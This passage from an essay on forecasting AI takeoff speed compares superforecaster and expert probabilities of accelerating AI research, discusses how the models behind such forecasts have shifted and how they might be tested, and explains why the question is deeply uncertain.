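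The newer surveys also give some reason to think that models matter. Superforecasters agreed with experts about data centers and expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks sooner than experts did. If they still think acceleration is less likely than experts do, as superforecasters did in the pilot, the reason is probably not that they expect less capable AI or fewer chips. But different people answered these surveys, so the comparison is rough.

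Formal modelers publish their equations, which makes the effect of a change easier to see. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) contains Lifland's predictions of when AI would match the best human coders. In April 2025, his model based on time horizons gave a median of 2027, with an 80% interval from 2025 to 2039. An updated version in May gave a median of 2029 and an interval from 2026 to 2052, which moved the late end of his range by 13 years. These are dates rather than takeoff speeds, but takeoff models contain many of the same modeling choices.

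A survey could separate the two sources of disagreement more directly by asking each forecaster for values of r and σ as well as a probability of acceleration, then putting everyone's values into the same equation. If forecasters' own probabilities differed much more than the calculated ones, most of the disagreement would come from their models or from inputs the survey had left out.

### Whether any forecast has been right

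None of the forecasts in the table has come due. The last two-year period that counts for METR's question covers 2027 and 2028. If 2027 brings two years' worth of progress at the old pace, 2028 would have to bring four years' worth to meet the threshold. Forethought's 50% may never be tested, because it applies only after full automation and only if people don't slow AI down.

Even a clear result would be weak evidence about whose probability was better. The experts gave the threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the superforecasters gave it 8%. If it happens in time, the experts will have given the actual outcome 2.5 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If it doesn't, the superforecasters will have given the actual outcome only 1.15 times the probability that the experts did (92% divided by 80%). It takes roughly 40 similar cases to reliably tell a 20% chance from an 8%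 chance, and the first takeoff will provide only one.

Forecasters can build a record on related questions in the meantime. Epoch AI looked back at a survey in which people predicted AI progress during 2025. About half the questions covered benchmarks related to AI research, and the rest covered effects such as cyberattacks and revenue. A good record on such questions is some reason, though not a strong one, to take someone's takeoff forecast more seriously, because a person can predict next year's benchmark scores well without knowing whether a shortage of compute will limit automated research.

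The closest thing to a test of a takeoff model so far is METR's November estimate for Anthropic. Under Kokotajlo's settings, the speed-up implied by that estimate had a less than 4% chance. A well-calibrated forecaster should see such a surprise about once in 25 tries, so this one is evidence against the model, but weak evidence because METR's estimate was very uncertain.

### The three parts of deep uncertainty

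Lempert, Popper and Bankes's definition of deep uncertainty covers the model, the probabilities of its inputs and the value of its outcomes.

People who study takeoff disagree about how to model it. Many start from the same growth equation, but they disagree about whether a shortage of compute limits progress, whether large numbers of AI researchers can usefully work in parallel, and whether having smarter researchers has the same effect as having more of them. The disagreement extends beyond modelers. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, and finds the field divided over whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

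Even that study's definition fits poorly with the equations. It describes AI that improves its successors faster each time, "resulting in exponential growth in AI capabilities". In the standard growth equation, exponential growth means every doubling takes equally long, so progress isn't speeding up in the takeoff modelers' sense.

Some inputs are easier to assign probabilities to than others. Forecasters largely agree about the growth of data centers, and AI companies could publish figures such as the share of their research spending that goes to compute. Forecasters agree much less about r. Forethought lists Epoch AI's estimates of r for other kinds of software: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimization), 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for problem solvers. A forecaster who thinks automated AI research will resemble chess programming should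 expect it to slow down, while one who thinks it will resemble work on problem solvers should expect it to accelerate strongly. More data from these fields would make each estimate more precise but wouldn't show which field is the best guide to AI research.

Takeoff speed is therefore deeply uncertain under the first two parts of the definition. An individual can still assign it a probability, because the definition concerns what the parties know and can agree on. But a government that plans around 20% instead of 8% is choosing whose judgment to trust. For METR's question, "8% to 20%" describes the evidence better than the average of 14%, though that range shows only the gap between the two groups' medians.

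The third part of the definition, the value of the outcomes, matters for deciding what to do about a takeoff, but much of the disagreement about outcomes is still about facts. METR asked superforecasters and experts how likely four extreme events were, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption in a single year. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for every event, and the experts' was above 18%. A gap remained even when they were asked to suppose a threefold or tenfold acceleration.

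Even if the two groups agreed on all these probabilities, they could want different policies. One person might accept a 20% chance of a very fast takeoff in order to get new medicines sooner, while another might give up years of progress to avoid it. Both would know better what they were risking if they had a better forecast, but it wouldn't settle which of them was right.
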